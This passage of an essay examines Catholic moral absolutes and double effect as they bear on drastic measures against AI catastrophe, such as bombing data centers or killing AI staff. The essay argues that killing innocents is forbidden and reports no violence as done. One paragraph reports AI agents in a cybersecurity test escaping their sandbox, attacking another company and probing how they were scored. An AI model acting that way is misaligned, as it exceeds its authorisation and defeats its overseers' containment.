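# Moral absolutes, double effect and drastic measures against AI catastrophe

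## The argument from catastrophe estimates to drastic measures

A moral absolute is a rule that forbids a kind of act without exception, whatever good the act might do. Christian discussions of such rules usually start from a line in Paul's letter to the Romans, which later writers condensed into the Pauline principle that one may not do evil so that good may come of it. Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, and the Catholic moralists who followed him worked out what such rules cover. The same tradition produced the principle of double effect, which sets the conditions under which a person may do something good or neutral while foreseeing, but not intending, a serious harm. Its classic cases come from war, self-defence and medicine.

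Artificial intelligence now supplies a case on a larger scale. Some researchers believe that a superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, could kill everyone on Earth. If they are right, almost any measure that prevents it can look cheap. Four such measures either have advocates or seem to follow from the same reasoning:

- A government bombs a data center that breaks international limits on AI training, a proposal best known from a 2023 essay in TIME by Eliezer Yudkowsky, cofounder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).
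- A government threatens force in advance, so that rivals hold back from building the most dangerous systems.
- Private individuals, with no public authority behind them, attack AI companies, their buildings or their staff.
- One group uses a powerful AI to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one, which AI safety writers call a pivotal act.

### Why some researchers expect a catastrophe

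The worry starts with how engineers build current AI systems. They train a large neural network on data instead of writing its goals by hand, and they cannot reliably tell what goals the finished network has. International Business Times Australia, in *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, summarises the case that Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, make in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that AI ability has no ceiling at the human level, and that the goals engineers specify in training will not remain the goals that matter once a system can rewrite itself. A system with alien goals and superhuman ability might then get rid of people because they are in its way. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project told Scripps News, in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, that he could easily imagine a much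 smarter version of today's AI tricking a human into building and releasing a virus. In a real but milder case in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. About 700 agents took part, mainly to find out how the test was scored, according to the Czech technology site SMARTmania, in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. The incident is good evidence that agents will do things nobody authorised, but much weaker evidence that they could wipe out a species.

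### How likely, and how likely is what?

The largest recent survey comes from the research group AI Impacts. The group has polled AI researchers four times since 2016, according to its *FAQ* on method. It ran the fourth round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, gives the details. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues. About 10% (2,052) replied, and the analysis kept 1,580. The main question asked for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, and the mean was 18.3% because a minority gave very high numbers. Across three pooled versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

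A year earlier the median had been 5% and the mean 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares these figures with the estimates of a Harvard audience that had chosen to attend a talk on the subject, whose median before the talk was around 50%. Estimates also vary with the wording of the question. In the 2023 round, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the share of researchers giving at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction ranged from 38% to 51% across different wordings.

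The survey's 10% covers more than human extinction, because "disempowerment" includes futures in which people live on without control over anything that matters. The question also sets no date. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about a narrower event, with several deadlines. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the panel estimated the chance of a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. That threshold is about 820 million deaths, far short of extinction. If AI progress is slow and AI is only a capable assistant by 2030, the median expert put the chance at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid and AI matches or beats the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks, the figures are 1%, 5% and 10%.

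Individual researchers often give higher estimates, with conditions that people tend to omit when repeating the figures. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about 50% but gives no time horizon. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70% within three years, assuming no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) reports both figures. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says at least 10%, which he considers absurdly high. His figure comes from a series of interviews whose makers, according to SMARTmania, admit that their sample is unrepresentative.

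Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans above 10% "within the next decade". The opening summary of a Los Angeles Times article, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), gives the period as "this decade". The journalist Shendruk (2026) gives the date as 2030 in *Stop trusting the extinction math*. Anyone using the estimate in a calculation would need to know which period it covers.

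Two other recent results give less support than they seem to. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models and got a median of 10%, with the middle 90% of answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models agree far more closely than human experts do, but this adds little, because they presumably learned from much the same texts, in which people repeat these figures. In a Cybernews poll of 103 researchers in October 2026, which the Romanian site Playtech covers in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30.4% thought it "very plausible" that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. However, "very plausible" is not a probability, so it can't be multiplied by a number of lives.

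### From the estimates to the strike

Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The argument for drastic measures relies on it. What follows is a reconstruction, and no particular advocate has put it in these words:

1. There is a substantial chance that superintelligence will kill everyone.
2. A drastic measure, such as a strike on a data center, would lower that chance.
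3. Extinction would kill about 8.2 billion people, so even a small cut in its probability saves a great many lives in expectation.
4. The measure's own expected death toll, including deaths in any war it sets off, is much smaller.
5. The right act is the one with the best expected outcome.
6. Therefore the strike is right.

The claim that the right act is the one with the best expected outcome is a form of consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends only on its consequences. Like the argument's other premises, it can be rejected, though it often goes unstated. People can take the catastrophe estimates seriously without accepting it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), for instance, cites estimates of 20% from the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and 10–25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei in calling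 for global coordination among companies and governments. Bengio's figure is for an outcome that "turns out catastrophic" and Amodei's is for something going badly wrong "on the scale of human civilization". Neither phrase has to mean extinction.

An example with invented numbers shows how the argument works. Suppose a strike on a data center is certain to kill 50 workers and has a 5% chance of starting a war that kills 10 million people. The strike also lowers the probability of human extinction by one percentage point, say from 10% to 9%.

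- Expected deaths from the strike: 50 + (0.05 × 10,000,000) = 500,050
- Expected lives saved: 0.01 × 8,200,000,000 = 82,000,000

The benefit exceeds the harm by about 164 to 1, and the margin is far larger if an advocate also counts the generations that extinction would prevent. The 50 workers' deaths are the only ones certain to happen, yet they make up one ten-thousandth of the harm.

In a hundred such situations, humanity would survive without the strike in 90, die out despite it in nine, and be saved by it in one. The workers would die in all hundred. An expected-value reasoner sees no problem with this, because the one success is worth so much. Many other people would object, though their reasons may be quite different from one another.

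### "The sums are wrong"

One reply accepts the method but disputes the estimates. Shendruk argues that the 10% figure sounds scientific but has no data behind it. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped found the field, defends the number but largely concedes the point. He told the BBC that 10% within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate" and also that "nobody knows how to estimate it", International Business Times Australia reports. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected in comments to Scripps News that a scientific claim must be possible to prove or disprove.

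An AI that could cause a war or a financial collapse may still be unable to cause human extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) maintains that an extinction argument has to show why intervention, biological survival and adaptation would all fail, given that people live scattered across the globe in very different circumstances. Eric Xing of Carnegie Mellon University, who holds doctorates in microbiology and computer science, argues that an engineered plague would probably not work, because the whole thing collapses if one piece is out of place.

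These objections lower the estimate, but not clearly by enough to defeat the argument. A risk that nobody can measure isn't necessarily small, and the example's ratio of 164 to 1 would still favor drastic measures if the estimate were much too high.

The claim that the strike would lower the risk has even less support. The argument depends on how much a particular strike would change the risk, but the surveys only measure how high the risk is. The closest evidence is the Forecasting Research Institute's gap between 2% and 10% by 2100, which suggests that slower progress might lower the risk by several percentage points. But those forecasts compare worlds that would differ in much besides the speed of AI, so they don't isolate the effect of bombing a building. A strike might delay a dangerous project by years, but it might also drive the work underground or persuade a rival government to race,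 in which case it would raise the risk instead of lowering it by one percentage point. The people who supply the estimates also disagree about whether slowing down is wise. When AI Impacts asked which global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster one, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one, according to Portfolio.

### "The sums do not settle it"

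A person could accept every number in the invented example and still refuse to order the strike, if they believe that killing innocent people as a means is absolutely prohibited. An absolute prohibition rules out the act whatever the benefit, whereas a large enough benefit could outweigh even a very great harm.

The quickest way to tell the two objections apart is to ask what would change the objector's mind. Someone who thinks the sums are wrong ought to drop the objection if better evidence arrives, such as a reliable forecast that the strike would cut the risk by five points and that no war would follow. The same evidence should not change an absolutist's mind. Sometimes a forbidden act would not have worked anyway, and because this is comfortable to believe, it is tempting to hold both views at once. But an absolute rule is only really tested when breaking it would have better expected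 results, which is why the example makes the expected benefit so much larger than the expected harm.

Whether the absolutist's prohibition covers the strike depends on more than the presence of the 50 workers. It also depends on what the attacker chooses and what he merely foresees, whether the workers count as innocent in the tradition's sense, and who gives the order.

### Religious absolutes in the AI debate so far

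Religious writers have published a good deal about AI, but hardly any of it discusses bombing data centers or other strikes, threats, private attacks or pivotal acts against AI developers. Readers can therefore easily mistake an author who cites a relevant moral rule for one who has judged these acts.

The Catholic writer Jansky comes closest to stating the rule in *Building Babel again*, where she writes, "We should never achieve a good end through intrinsically evil means." She applies this to AI companies whose good intentions lead them to overlook present harm. Her examples are data centers that strain farmland, water and the electricity grid, construction that pushes families out of their homes, and automated screening of job applicants. She does not say which of these is intrinsically evil. Several look more like side effects, which the Catholic tradition would normally judge by double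 effect, though this is an inference from the tradition's rules and she does not make the point herself. Her main authority is Pope Leo XIV's 2026 encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas*, which deals mostly with present-day AI.

In *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence*, Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan and an AI adviser to the Vatican, sets out several absolutes. AI systems must never make lethal decisions, and building systems that nobody can control is "morally unacceptable". He would not let anyone develop superintelligence without clear public consent and a broad scientific consensus that it is safe. So he condemns the project that the drastic measures aim to stop. He asks for binding international treaties and red lines with independent oversight, but he does not discuss what a government may do to someone who crosses a red line.

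Catholic Moral Theology's *Are Chatbots Like War?* takes criteria that theologians devised for decisions about armed force and applies them by analogy to the decision to use a chatbot. These just-war criteria are just cause, right intention, last resort, and causing no graver evils than the one to be removed. The essay also treats some uses of AI, such as autonomous weapons and deepfakes, as always forbidden, and mentions other Catholic scholars who think that using a chatbot is always evil. It does not discuss the use of force against the people who build AI.

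## The rule against doing evil for the sake of good, and acts that are always wrong

The rule that an absolutist would invoke against the strike comes from the third chapter of Romans, where Paul is defending himself. He argues that human unfaithfulness does not cancel God's faithfulness, and even makes God's justice easier to see. He then has an objector draw the wrong conclusion by asking why God still condemns him as a sinner if his falsehood adds to God's glory, and why people should not do evil so that good may come of it. Some people were claiming that Paul taught doing evil for the sake of good, and he replies that they deserve their penalty. The notes in USCCB's *Romans*, the Bible text of the American Catholic bishops, identify this as the style of the diatribe, in which a speaker raises objections in order to answer them. A cross-reference there points to chapter 6, where Paul rejects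 the similar idea that people should go on sinning so that God will give more grace.

The "evil" in Paul's verse is sin and the "good" is honour to God, according to TIPs' *Translation commentary on Romans 3:8*, a guide for Bible translators. So Paul was not discussing whether to kill a few people to save many. He doesn't list evil acts or argue for the principle, apparently because he thinks nobody decent would dispute it. Later Christians still took a general rule from the verse, with some reason. If a believer may not sin even to honour God, it is hard to think of a lesser good that would excuse him.

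### Augustine on lying to catch liars

More than three centuries later, the bishop Augustine had to decide whether the verse ruled out a spying operation. The Priscillianists, a Christian sect, thought it right to hide their beliefs by lying and even by perjury. Some Catholics wanted to pose as members to expose the sect, and a man named Consentius had sent Augustine writings in favour of the plan. Augustine replied in *To Consentius, Against Lying*, which an editor's note dates to 420, that the plan amounted to doing evil so that good may come.

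Some of his arguments concern results. A spy who praises the sect's founder to win trust may strengthen the belief of someone who was wavering. A Priscillianist who poses as a Catholic at least repeats Catholic doctrine, so the people he fools come to no harm by believing it. Converts who learn how the Church caught them will wonder whether it is still lying to them. The spy is certain to blaspheme but may not win any converts. The Church had also already found and corrected many members of the sect without lying. These arguments resemble the reply that someone has miscalculated the consequences, and a person could answer them by designing a better plan.

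Augustine's main argument applies however well the plan works. Some acts, he writes, are good or bad depending on the reason for them. Feeding a poor man is good if the giver acts from pity and a sin if he wants to show off. But theft, adultery and blasphemy are evil in themselves, and no reason makes them right. If only the reason counted, any crime could be just and even praiseworthy, including robbing the rich to give to the poor, taking money for false testimony and spending it on charity, or forging wills so that estates go to heirs who will feed the hungry. He accepts that stealing from pity is less serious than stealing from greed, but it is still a sin, and nobody has a duty to sin.

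Augustine then takes up the proposal closest to the argument for drastic measures, that a person should commit a lesser sin to keep others from committing greater ones. His example is Lot, who in Genesis offers his two daughters to a violent mob to protect his guests. Augustine thinks fear clouded Lot's judgement. If this is allowed, he argues, people must also commit fewer sins to prevent more, and an enemy can make a good man do anything by threatening to do something worse. Each person has to answer for his own wrongdoing and shouldn't commit a great crime for fear that somebody else will commit a greater one. Lot still owed his guests protection, and he should have done everything else he could. Applied to AI, this means that if a reckless developer releases a system that kills millions, the developer is guilty of those deaths, and a person who could have prevented them only by murdering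 the developer is not.

Augustine imagines a sick man who asks whether his only son is alive. The son has died, the news would probably kill the father, and silence would give the truth away. Augustine admits that the case moves him greatly, but he still refuses to lie. He asks whether a man's chastity would be murder if a woman died of grief because he would not sleep with her. The comparison shows that a refusal can lead to a death without being a killing. But it works against lying only for readers who already think a kind lie is wrong in the way adultery is, and many people don't.

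In Augustine's last hard case, a man will lose eternal salvation unless someone baptises him, and the baptiser can only get past the man's guards by lying to them. Augustine still forbids the lie. This is a useful precedent for arguments about extinction, because a Christian of his time would have thought the eternal loss of a soul worse than any number of earthly deaths. He does allow people to hide the truth by staying silent, which he doesn't count as lying. He defends Abraham for telling strangers that Sarah was his sister, which was true, while leaving out that she was his wife.

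### Object, intention and circumstances

Medieval thinkers took more than a century to settle what makes an act "evil in itself", if its results and motive do not. John Finnis recounts the debate in *Veritatis Splendor* (2015), which is named after the papal letter it supports. Finnis, an Oxford legal philosopher, is a committed defender of moral absolutes and sat on the Vatican's International Theological Commission while it was drafting a document on the subject. In the twelfth century, Peter Abelard argued, ambiguously, that outward behaviour is morally indifferent and that morality depends entirely on intention. Peter Lombard, whose *Sentences* became a standard textbook, replied with Augustine's passage on acts that are sins in themselves, and concluded that their wrongness doesn't come from the agent's purpose or will.

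That left a puzzle, because an act in which the will plays no part hardly seems to be anybody's act. Finnis explains that Aquinas solved it by distinguishing two ways of willing something, intending an end and choosing a means to it. When an act is wrong in itself, the choice of means makes it wrong, and a good end can't change that. A man who steals to feed the poor wills the theft as well as the feeding.

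In the *Summa Theologiae* Aquinas therefore judges an act by its object (what the agent chooses to do), its end and its circumstances. An act is good only if all three are in order, and a serious defect in any one makes it bad. Giving money to a beggar out of vanity is bad because of the end, and giving him stolen money is bad because of the means. It follows, as Finnis stresses, that once a person notices that an option involves choosing something evil in itself, he can stop deliberating about it, because nothing he learns later about its benefits will make it good.

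Two of Aquinas's conclusions in the *Summa* matter for AI. The first is that it is never lawful to kill an innocent person. In his view, a community may execute a criminal who endangers it, but innocent people sustain the common good, so killing them cannot serve it. The second is that nobody may lie to rescue another person from danger, whatever the danger, although he cites Augustine to allow prudently concealing the truth. The *Catechism of the Catholic Church*, the official summary of Catholic teaching, states the Pauline principle as a rule for every case in paragraph 1789. Paragraph 1756 lists blasphemy, perjury, murder and adultery as examples of acts that no intention or circumstance can make right.

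### What the rule needs before it forbids anything

Taken alone, "do not do evil so that good may come" doesn't tell anyone which acts to avoid. It does its work inside a longer argument:

1. Killing an innocent person as a means is morally evil.
2. Nobody may do what is morally evil so that good may come of it.
3. So nobody may kill an innocent person as a means, however much good would come of it.

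The second line is Paul's rule against doing evil for the sake of good. Almost everyone accepts it, since it amounts to little more than the claim that forbidden acts are forbidden. People disagree about the first line, and about which other acts could be put in it. The word "evil" must also mean the same thing throughout. A surgeon who opens a patient's chest causes pain and injury for the sake of good, so if "evil" covered every harm, the rule would forbid surgery.

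The most authoritative modern Catholic statement of the whole argument is *Veritatis Splendor* (John Paul II, 1993), a letter to the world's bishops, which argues that some acts are always wrong. It distinguishes negative precepts, which forbid an act, from positive ones, which command something. A positive precept, such as a duty to help people in danger, leaves room for prudence, because another duty may be more urgent. A negative precept against an intrinsically evil act (one that is wrong because of what the agent chooses in doing it) binds without exception.

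A prohibition can be absolute and still be possible to keep. Positive duties, such as the duty to rescue, can conflict when a rescuer can reach only one of two drowning people, but a person can normally obey every prohibition at once by refraining from the forbidden acts. The duty to protect humanity from a dangerous AI is a positive duty. On this account it can demand a great deal, including money, political effort, lawful force and personal risk, but not murder. Augustine put the same point in terms of ability, saying that a man who sees he can save others only by sinning should think of himself as having nothing left that he may do.

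Keeping the rule may then lead to deaths. John Paul II responds by citing the martyrs and Susanna in the Book of Daniel, who refused to sleep with two corrupt judges even though they threatened her with death. These examples show that a person can sanely prefer to die rather than do wrong. They are less helpful for thinking about catastrophe, because Susanna and the martyrs were risking their own lives. A president who refuses a strike that would have prevented extinction accepts the deaths of billions of people who never agreed to die for the rule.

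In that case the tradition distinguishes doing an evil from tolerating one. John Paul II quotes Paul VI, who taught that one may sometimes tolerate a lesser moral evil to avoid a greater one, but may never do evil, even for the gravest reasons. If the only way to stop a reckless AI company were to murder its staff, a government that left the company alone would be tolerating the recklessness, whereas one that killed the staff would be committing murder. Toleration can still be wrong, and if a court order would stop the company, the government has no excuse for not seeking one. Finnis notes that critics in Augustine's day thought the distinction too convenient and argued that a person is responsible for whatever he willingly allows as well as for what he does. If they are right, no one can keep an absolute prohibition on killing when killing would save lives, since refusing to kill would also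 count as killing.

### How John Paul II identifies acts that are always wrong

John Paul II writes that to find the object of an act, one has to take the point of view of the person acting. The object is "the proximate end of a deliberate decision", which he contrasts with a merely physical process or event. The Jesuit theologian Peter Knauer, a critic of the encyclical, illustrates the same idea with an example that Richard McCormick summarizes in *Some Early Reactions to Veritatis Splendor* (1994). When one person hands money to another, he may be paying a debt, making a loan, giving alms or offering a bribe, and nobody can judge the act until they know which.

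John Paul II holds that an act is intrinsically evil when its object by its nature contradicts the good of the person. Good intentions and special circumstances can make such an act less bad, but not right. He also gives a theological reason, that such an object can't be directed towards God, and a secular reader will not accept it. But he presents the good of the person as something reason can recognise, so a secular reader can assess that part of his account separately.

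He takes his examples from a list by the Second Vatican Council, the worldwide meeting of Catholic bishops in the 1960s. The list includes homicide, genocide, abortion, euthanasia, suicide, mutilation, torture, attempts to coerce the spirit, arbitrary imprisonment, deportation, slavery, prostitution, trafficking, subhuman living conditions and degrading conditions of work.

According to McCormick, the theologian Lisa Cahill objected that the list's items are on different levels, and that words like "murder" name an act together with the conditions that make it immoral. "Arbitrary imprisonment" does this too, because "arbitrary" already excludes the lawful jailing of a burglar. "Homicide" on the list also can't mean every act that kills a human being, since Catholic moralists have long allowed killing in self-defence. To decide whether a particular drastic measure is on the list, a reader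 therefore has to settle first what kind of act it is.

### A dispute over where the idea began

John Paul II says that the Church accepts the teaching of Scripture when it teaches that some acts are intrinsically evil. But the historian of theology John Dedek claimed in 1980 that the concept originated with the fourteenth-century theologian Durand of St. Pourçain. The page of the University of Vienna research project *The Origin(s), Meaning, and Relevance of the Concept of Intrinsic Evil* includes both statements, along with a passage from Aquinas, who died before Durand's career began, on sins whose external acts are "evil in themselves", such as theft, adultery and murder.

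The passage from Aquinas and Augustine's section on works evil in themselves are strong evidence that the idea is older than Durand. But Dedek's claim may be narrower than it looks, since he was writing about fornication and about a particular term. The passage from Aquinas also gives the other side some support. Aquinas explains that such an act is evil in its nature because it lacks the circumstances it ought to have, which suggests that calling an act theft or murder already takes its circumstances into account. John Duns Scotus, as Finnis relates, instead traced the wrongness of acts such as killing and adultery to a divine command added to their objects, so that God could in principle make exceptions. Finnis points out that even this view gave no human being the right to make an exception for a good cause.

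For a Catholic, the age of the idea affects its authority, but it matters less to whether the idea is true, since a fourteenth-century theologian could have been the first to state something correct.

### Proportionalism and the charge of begging the question

The sharpest modern dispute is over the first line of the argument, and it began among Catholics. Proportionalism is the view that no concrete kind of act is wrong apart from its balance of goods and harms. As John Paul II describes it, its supporters classify life, death, health and the loss of property as "pre-moral" goods and evils. They hold that a person's moral goodness depends on his devotion to values such as love and justice, while the rightness of an act depends on the proportion between its good and bad effects, so no particular act would be forbidden in every circumstance.

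McCormick, a Jesuit at the University of Notre Dame, was one of the theologians under attack, so his survey of the reactions is partisan, but it sets out his side's case well. He objects that the encyclical caricatures proportionalism. He insists that no proportionalist thinks a good intention can justify a wrong act, because nothing can. He says they dispute how to decide whether an act is wrong.

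Knauer, who started the discussion, contrasts killing with murder, taking property with theft, false statements with lying, and amputation with mutilation. The second term in each pair applies when the person has no "commensurate reason" for the harm. If he has such a reason, it belongs to the object of the act and the harm counts as indirect. Fuchs went further and included the basic act, its special circumstances and the consequences the agent can foresee in the object. On this view, killing in self-defence and killing during a robbery are different acts.

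The German Jesuit Bruno Schüller made the logical point that an act wrong by its object is of course always wrong if one has already described the object as wrong. People must still decide what to count as part of the object, and McCormick argues that they often do so by consulting a moral judgement they reached on other grounds. He uses the example of lying, which for Augustine and Kant includes every deliberate falsehood. Other moralists define a lie as a falsehood told to someone who has a right to the truth. Both groups can say that lying is always wrong and still disagree about whether to deceive a murderer who is looking for his victim. The older Catholic textbooks similarly defined theft as taking property against the owner's *reasonable* will, so that a starving man who takes bread is not stealing.

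The charge is that using the Pauline principle to settle a contested case begs the question. Paul condemned only moral evil. If an act causes a death, it does harm, but showing that it does moral evil takes a further argument, and quoting Romans doesn't provide one.

Finnis answers the complaint about circular definitions. He says the absolute norms that matter forbid acts that a person can recognise without first deciding whether they are wrong. The norm against killing forbids doing something in order to bring about the death of an innocent person, rather than "killing unjustly", so it is not a tautology. The word "innocent" still has some moral content, but much less than "unjust", since one can usually establish whether somebody is taking part in an attack without a theory of ethics.

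To show that a moral norm has no exceptions, its defenders argue from what choosing to break it does to the person who chooses. In McCormick's summary, the philosopher Martin Rhonheimer holds that choosing to kill someone sets one's will against that person's life, whatever one hopes to gain by it. He accuses his opponents of looking at actions from outside, as events that cause results. Finnis adds that a person who chooses such an act makes himself into someone who is willing to do it, and that no tally of outcomes can include this effect. He and John Paul II also deny that anyone can make such a tally, an argument that depends on uncertainty as much as on absolutes.

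McCormick asks why every choice to deceive a person or take a life must be a rejection of truth or of life itself. This is hard to answer for lying, because someone who misleads a murderer seems to value truth as much as anybody and to think only that the murderer has no claim to it. The question has less force against the norm on killing when the killer needs the victim dead. It isn't obvious how he could want a man's death as the means to his plan and still respect the man's life, even if he is sorry about it.

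The defenders have a second argument that will persuade fewer outsiders. Germain Grisez, an American philosopher, argued that the Pope's case rests on revelation, so dissenting theologians must admit that they were mistaken, admit that they do not believe God's word, or claim that the Pope has badly misread the Bible. Sean Fagan replied that they could also dissent respectfully, and Fuchs thought it incompetent to look for a catalogue of intrinsically evil acts in Romans 3:8. Fuchs seems to be right about that verse, which states the principle but does not list any acts. Finnis asks how anyone can tell when a reason is *not* proportionate, which proportionalists find harder to answer. Knauer answers that the act must do justice to the value at stake "in the long run and overall", where the value is life in general and not just the one life. An advocate of killing AI engineers would say that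 his plan meets that test.

Even so, the parties are closer on killing than their dispute suggests. Cahill thought there was little disagreement that intentionally killing an innocent person is wrong. McCormick said that no Catholic theologian would defend murder, genocide or torture, and he suspected that the acts the Pope most wanted to condemn were contraception, sterilisation and masturbation. So a proportionalist need not favour killing engineers, and McCormick himself had reasons to oppose it.

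Later critics have objected more to the label "intrinsically evil" than to particular prohibitions. The theologian Joseph Selling, quoted on the University of Vienna page, thinks the phrase confuses more than it clarifies and cuts short moral judgement. Fuchs feared that rules of this kind might also ask too much of Christians in their actual lives. Selling's warning applies to the AI debate. Someone who calls bombing a data center intrinsically evil has skipped the work of moral judgement, because "bombing a data center" describes a method and leaves open what the attacker chooses. The Dominican Herbert McCabe thought the encyclical defended a good thesis badly. In his view, communities need absolute prohibitions on acts that destroy the basis of living together, such as killing the innocent, but Christian morality is mostly about virtue.

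### Sorting the acts that AI measures might involve

None of these writers discusses AI, so the classification below is an inference from their rules. It covers kinds of act, and a single measure may involve several kinds.

- Killing staff in order to stop a project is direct killing, meaning killing as an end or a means. The tradition excludes it absolutely if the staff are innocent in its sense, that is, not engaged in an attack or in grave wrongdoing that would make force against them permissible. Guards, cleaners and electricians at a data center are the clearest cases.
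- Destroying a city or a wide region together with its inhabitants, in order to eliminate the computers somewhere inside it, falls under a separate absolute. The Second Vatican Council condemned every act of war that aims indiscriminately at such destruction, as Finnis recalls, and did so while accepting that the just defence of a country may need force.
- Torturing an engineer to learn where a company keeps a copy of its model is on the Council's list. Kidnapping her so that she can't work would count as arbitrary imprisonment. Arresting her under a law that bans the project would not, provided that the law and the trial were fair.
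- Lying is always wrong for Augustine and Aquinas, and many other moralists disagree. An activist who joins an AI company under a false identity to expose its plans is doing almost exactly what Consentius's friends proposed. So is a researcher who fakes a frightening test result to get a project shut down. Declining to reveal one's opinions at a job interview is not a lie on either account.
- Destroying property is not on the list. Neither is breaking into a network to disable computers, so long as the damage stops there.

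The absence of property from the list matters because most of the proposed measures target chips and buildings. It doesn't follow that anyone may destroy them. Aquinas and Augustine both call theft evil in itself, and wrecking a person's goods wrongs him in much the same way as taking them. But unlike the norm against killing, the textbook definition of theft has an exception, since taking a person's goods is not theft if his refusal is unreasonable. By analogy, an owner who is about to cause a catastrophe with a machine can't reasonably insist on keeping it running. Whether someone may smash the machine then depends on how great and how certain the danger is, and on who has the authority to act. Such reasons can justify destroying a computer, but never killing an innocent person as a means.

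Augustine's practical warning about lies also applies here, whether or not one accepts his absolute ban on lying. Researchers who warn about AI depend on the public believing evidence it can't check. Anyone who fakes an alarming result gives people a reason to doubt later results, including true ones.

### Can "killing engineers" become "saving humanity"?

If the object of an act depends on what the agent chooses, he may seem free to choose a better description of it. Suppose a man plans to kill the only six people who know how to finish a dangerous system. He says that he is choosing to save humanity, not to commit murder, and that the six deaths are part of saving it.

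The American philosopher Russell Hittinger accused proportionalists of permitting this move. He argued that an agent could make up the moral character of his own act by shifting his intention, and he gave "killing for world peace" as an example of what might follow. McCormick rejected the example, replying that killing for world peace is a complete act with its own object, to which the killer adds a further motive. "Killing six engineers to save humanity" has the same form. The redescription therefore fails for John Paul II, for whom the object is the nearest thing chosen and saving humanity is a more remote aim, and also for McCormick, his best-known American critic. It might succeed under Fuchs's definition, which includes foreseeable consequences in the object, but Fuchs would still have had to decide whether the act as a whole was right.

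McCormick drew the line by appealing to experience. He noted that most people see removing a kidney from a living donor and giving it to a patient as one act of transplantation, not as a mutilation followed by a good deed. They don't see the shooting of an engineer and the survival of humanity in that way. Appeals to what most people see are shaky, especially in a case that nobody has faced. The agent's own plan gives better evidence here. Finnis says that the deliberation of the person choosing an act determines what kind of act it is. The man with the list of six names has to find out where they live, obtain a weapon and make sure that each of them is dead. Saving humanity is his reason for taking these steps, but that goal doesn't specify what the steps are.

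People can also describe an act too narrowly. An attacker may say that he only pulled a trigger or typed a command, and that physical processes caused the harm. John Paul II also rules this out by denying that the object of an act is a merely physical event, since nobody deliberates about moving a finger for its own sake.

A change of description is legitimate when it reports a real change in what the person chooses. An engineer who cuts the power to a laboratory to ruin a competitor commits sabotage. If she cuts it to stop a system inside that is attacking a hospital's network, "sabotage" is the wrong word, much as "theft" is the wrong word for the starving man's taking bread. Her plan doesn't require anyone to be hurt, whereas the plan of the man with six names fails if the engineers survive and go back to work.

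## Double effect: harm intended and harm foreseen

A ban on killing innocent people as a means does not settle whether an attack that kills the 50 workers in the imagined data center is wrong, because the attacker may intend only to destroy the machines. Catholic moralists use the principle of double effect to judge deaths that an agent foresees but does not intend. They usually trace the principle to a short passage in which Aquinas discusses killing in self-defense.

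### Aquinas on self-defence

Augustine wrote that a man may not kill someone to avoid being killed himself, unless he is a soldier or holds public office and acts for others. In CCEL's *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense*, an English text of the relevant article of the *Summa*, Aquinas quotes this as an objection. He answers that one act can have two effects, only one of which the agent intends. A man who fights off an attacker might save his own life and also kill the attacker. A person's intention determines what kind of act he performs, and this man intends to stay alive, so he does nothing unlawful.

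Aquinas sets two limits on self-defence. Using more violence than the defence needs is unlawful, even with a good intention, and a private person may not intend the attacker's death. Soldiers and officers of the law may intend it, because they act for the common good, though they too sin if they act from private hatred.

Aquinas considers the objection that nobody may commit adultery to save his own life, so it seems odd that he may kill to save it. He replies that adultery is not necessarily directed to preserving one's life, whereas self-defense is, and a death sometimes results from it. He therefore isn't making an exception to the rule against doing evil for the sake of good, because in his view the defender never chose the evil. In the next article, on accidental killing, he adds that good aims are not enough, since someone who does a lawful thing without due care is still guilty if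 a person dies as a result.

The USCCB's *Catechism of the Catholic Church* quotes Aquinas's limit on force in explaining why someone forced to deal an attacker a lethal blow is not guilty of murder. It adds that defence can be a grave duty for anyone responsible for the lives of others, which would include a head of government.

Scholars disagree about whether Aquinas was stating the later principle. According to Černý, the dispute is about the Latin phrases for what lies within an agent's intention and what lies beside it. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, takes Aquinas to assume that a defender can foresee the attacker's death with certainty and still not intend it. On another reading, Aquinas only forbids the defender to make killing the goal that guides how he fights. His remark that a death "sometimes" results fits an uncertain outcome better than a certain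 one, which slightly favours the second reading. The Virtue Blog's *Aquinas, self defense, and the new natural law* (2016) argues that Grisez and Finnis, who draw on Aquinas to defend absolute norms, have misread Aquinas's article. In any case, Aquinas is discussing attackers here, so extending a similar justification to bystanders needs a separate argument.

### Four conditions and two bombers

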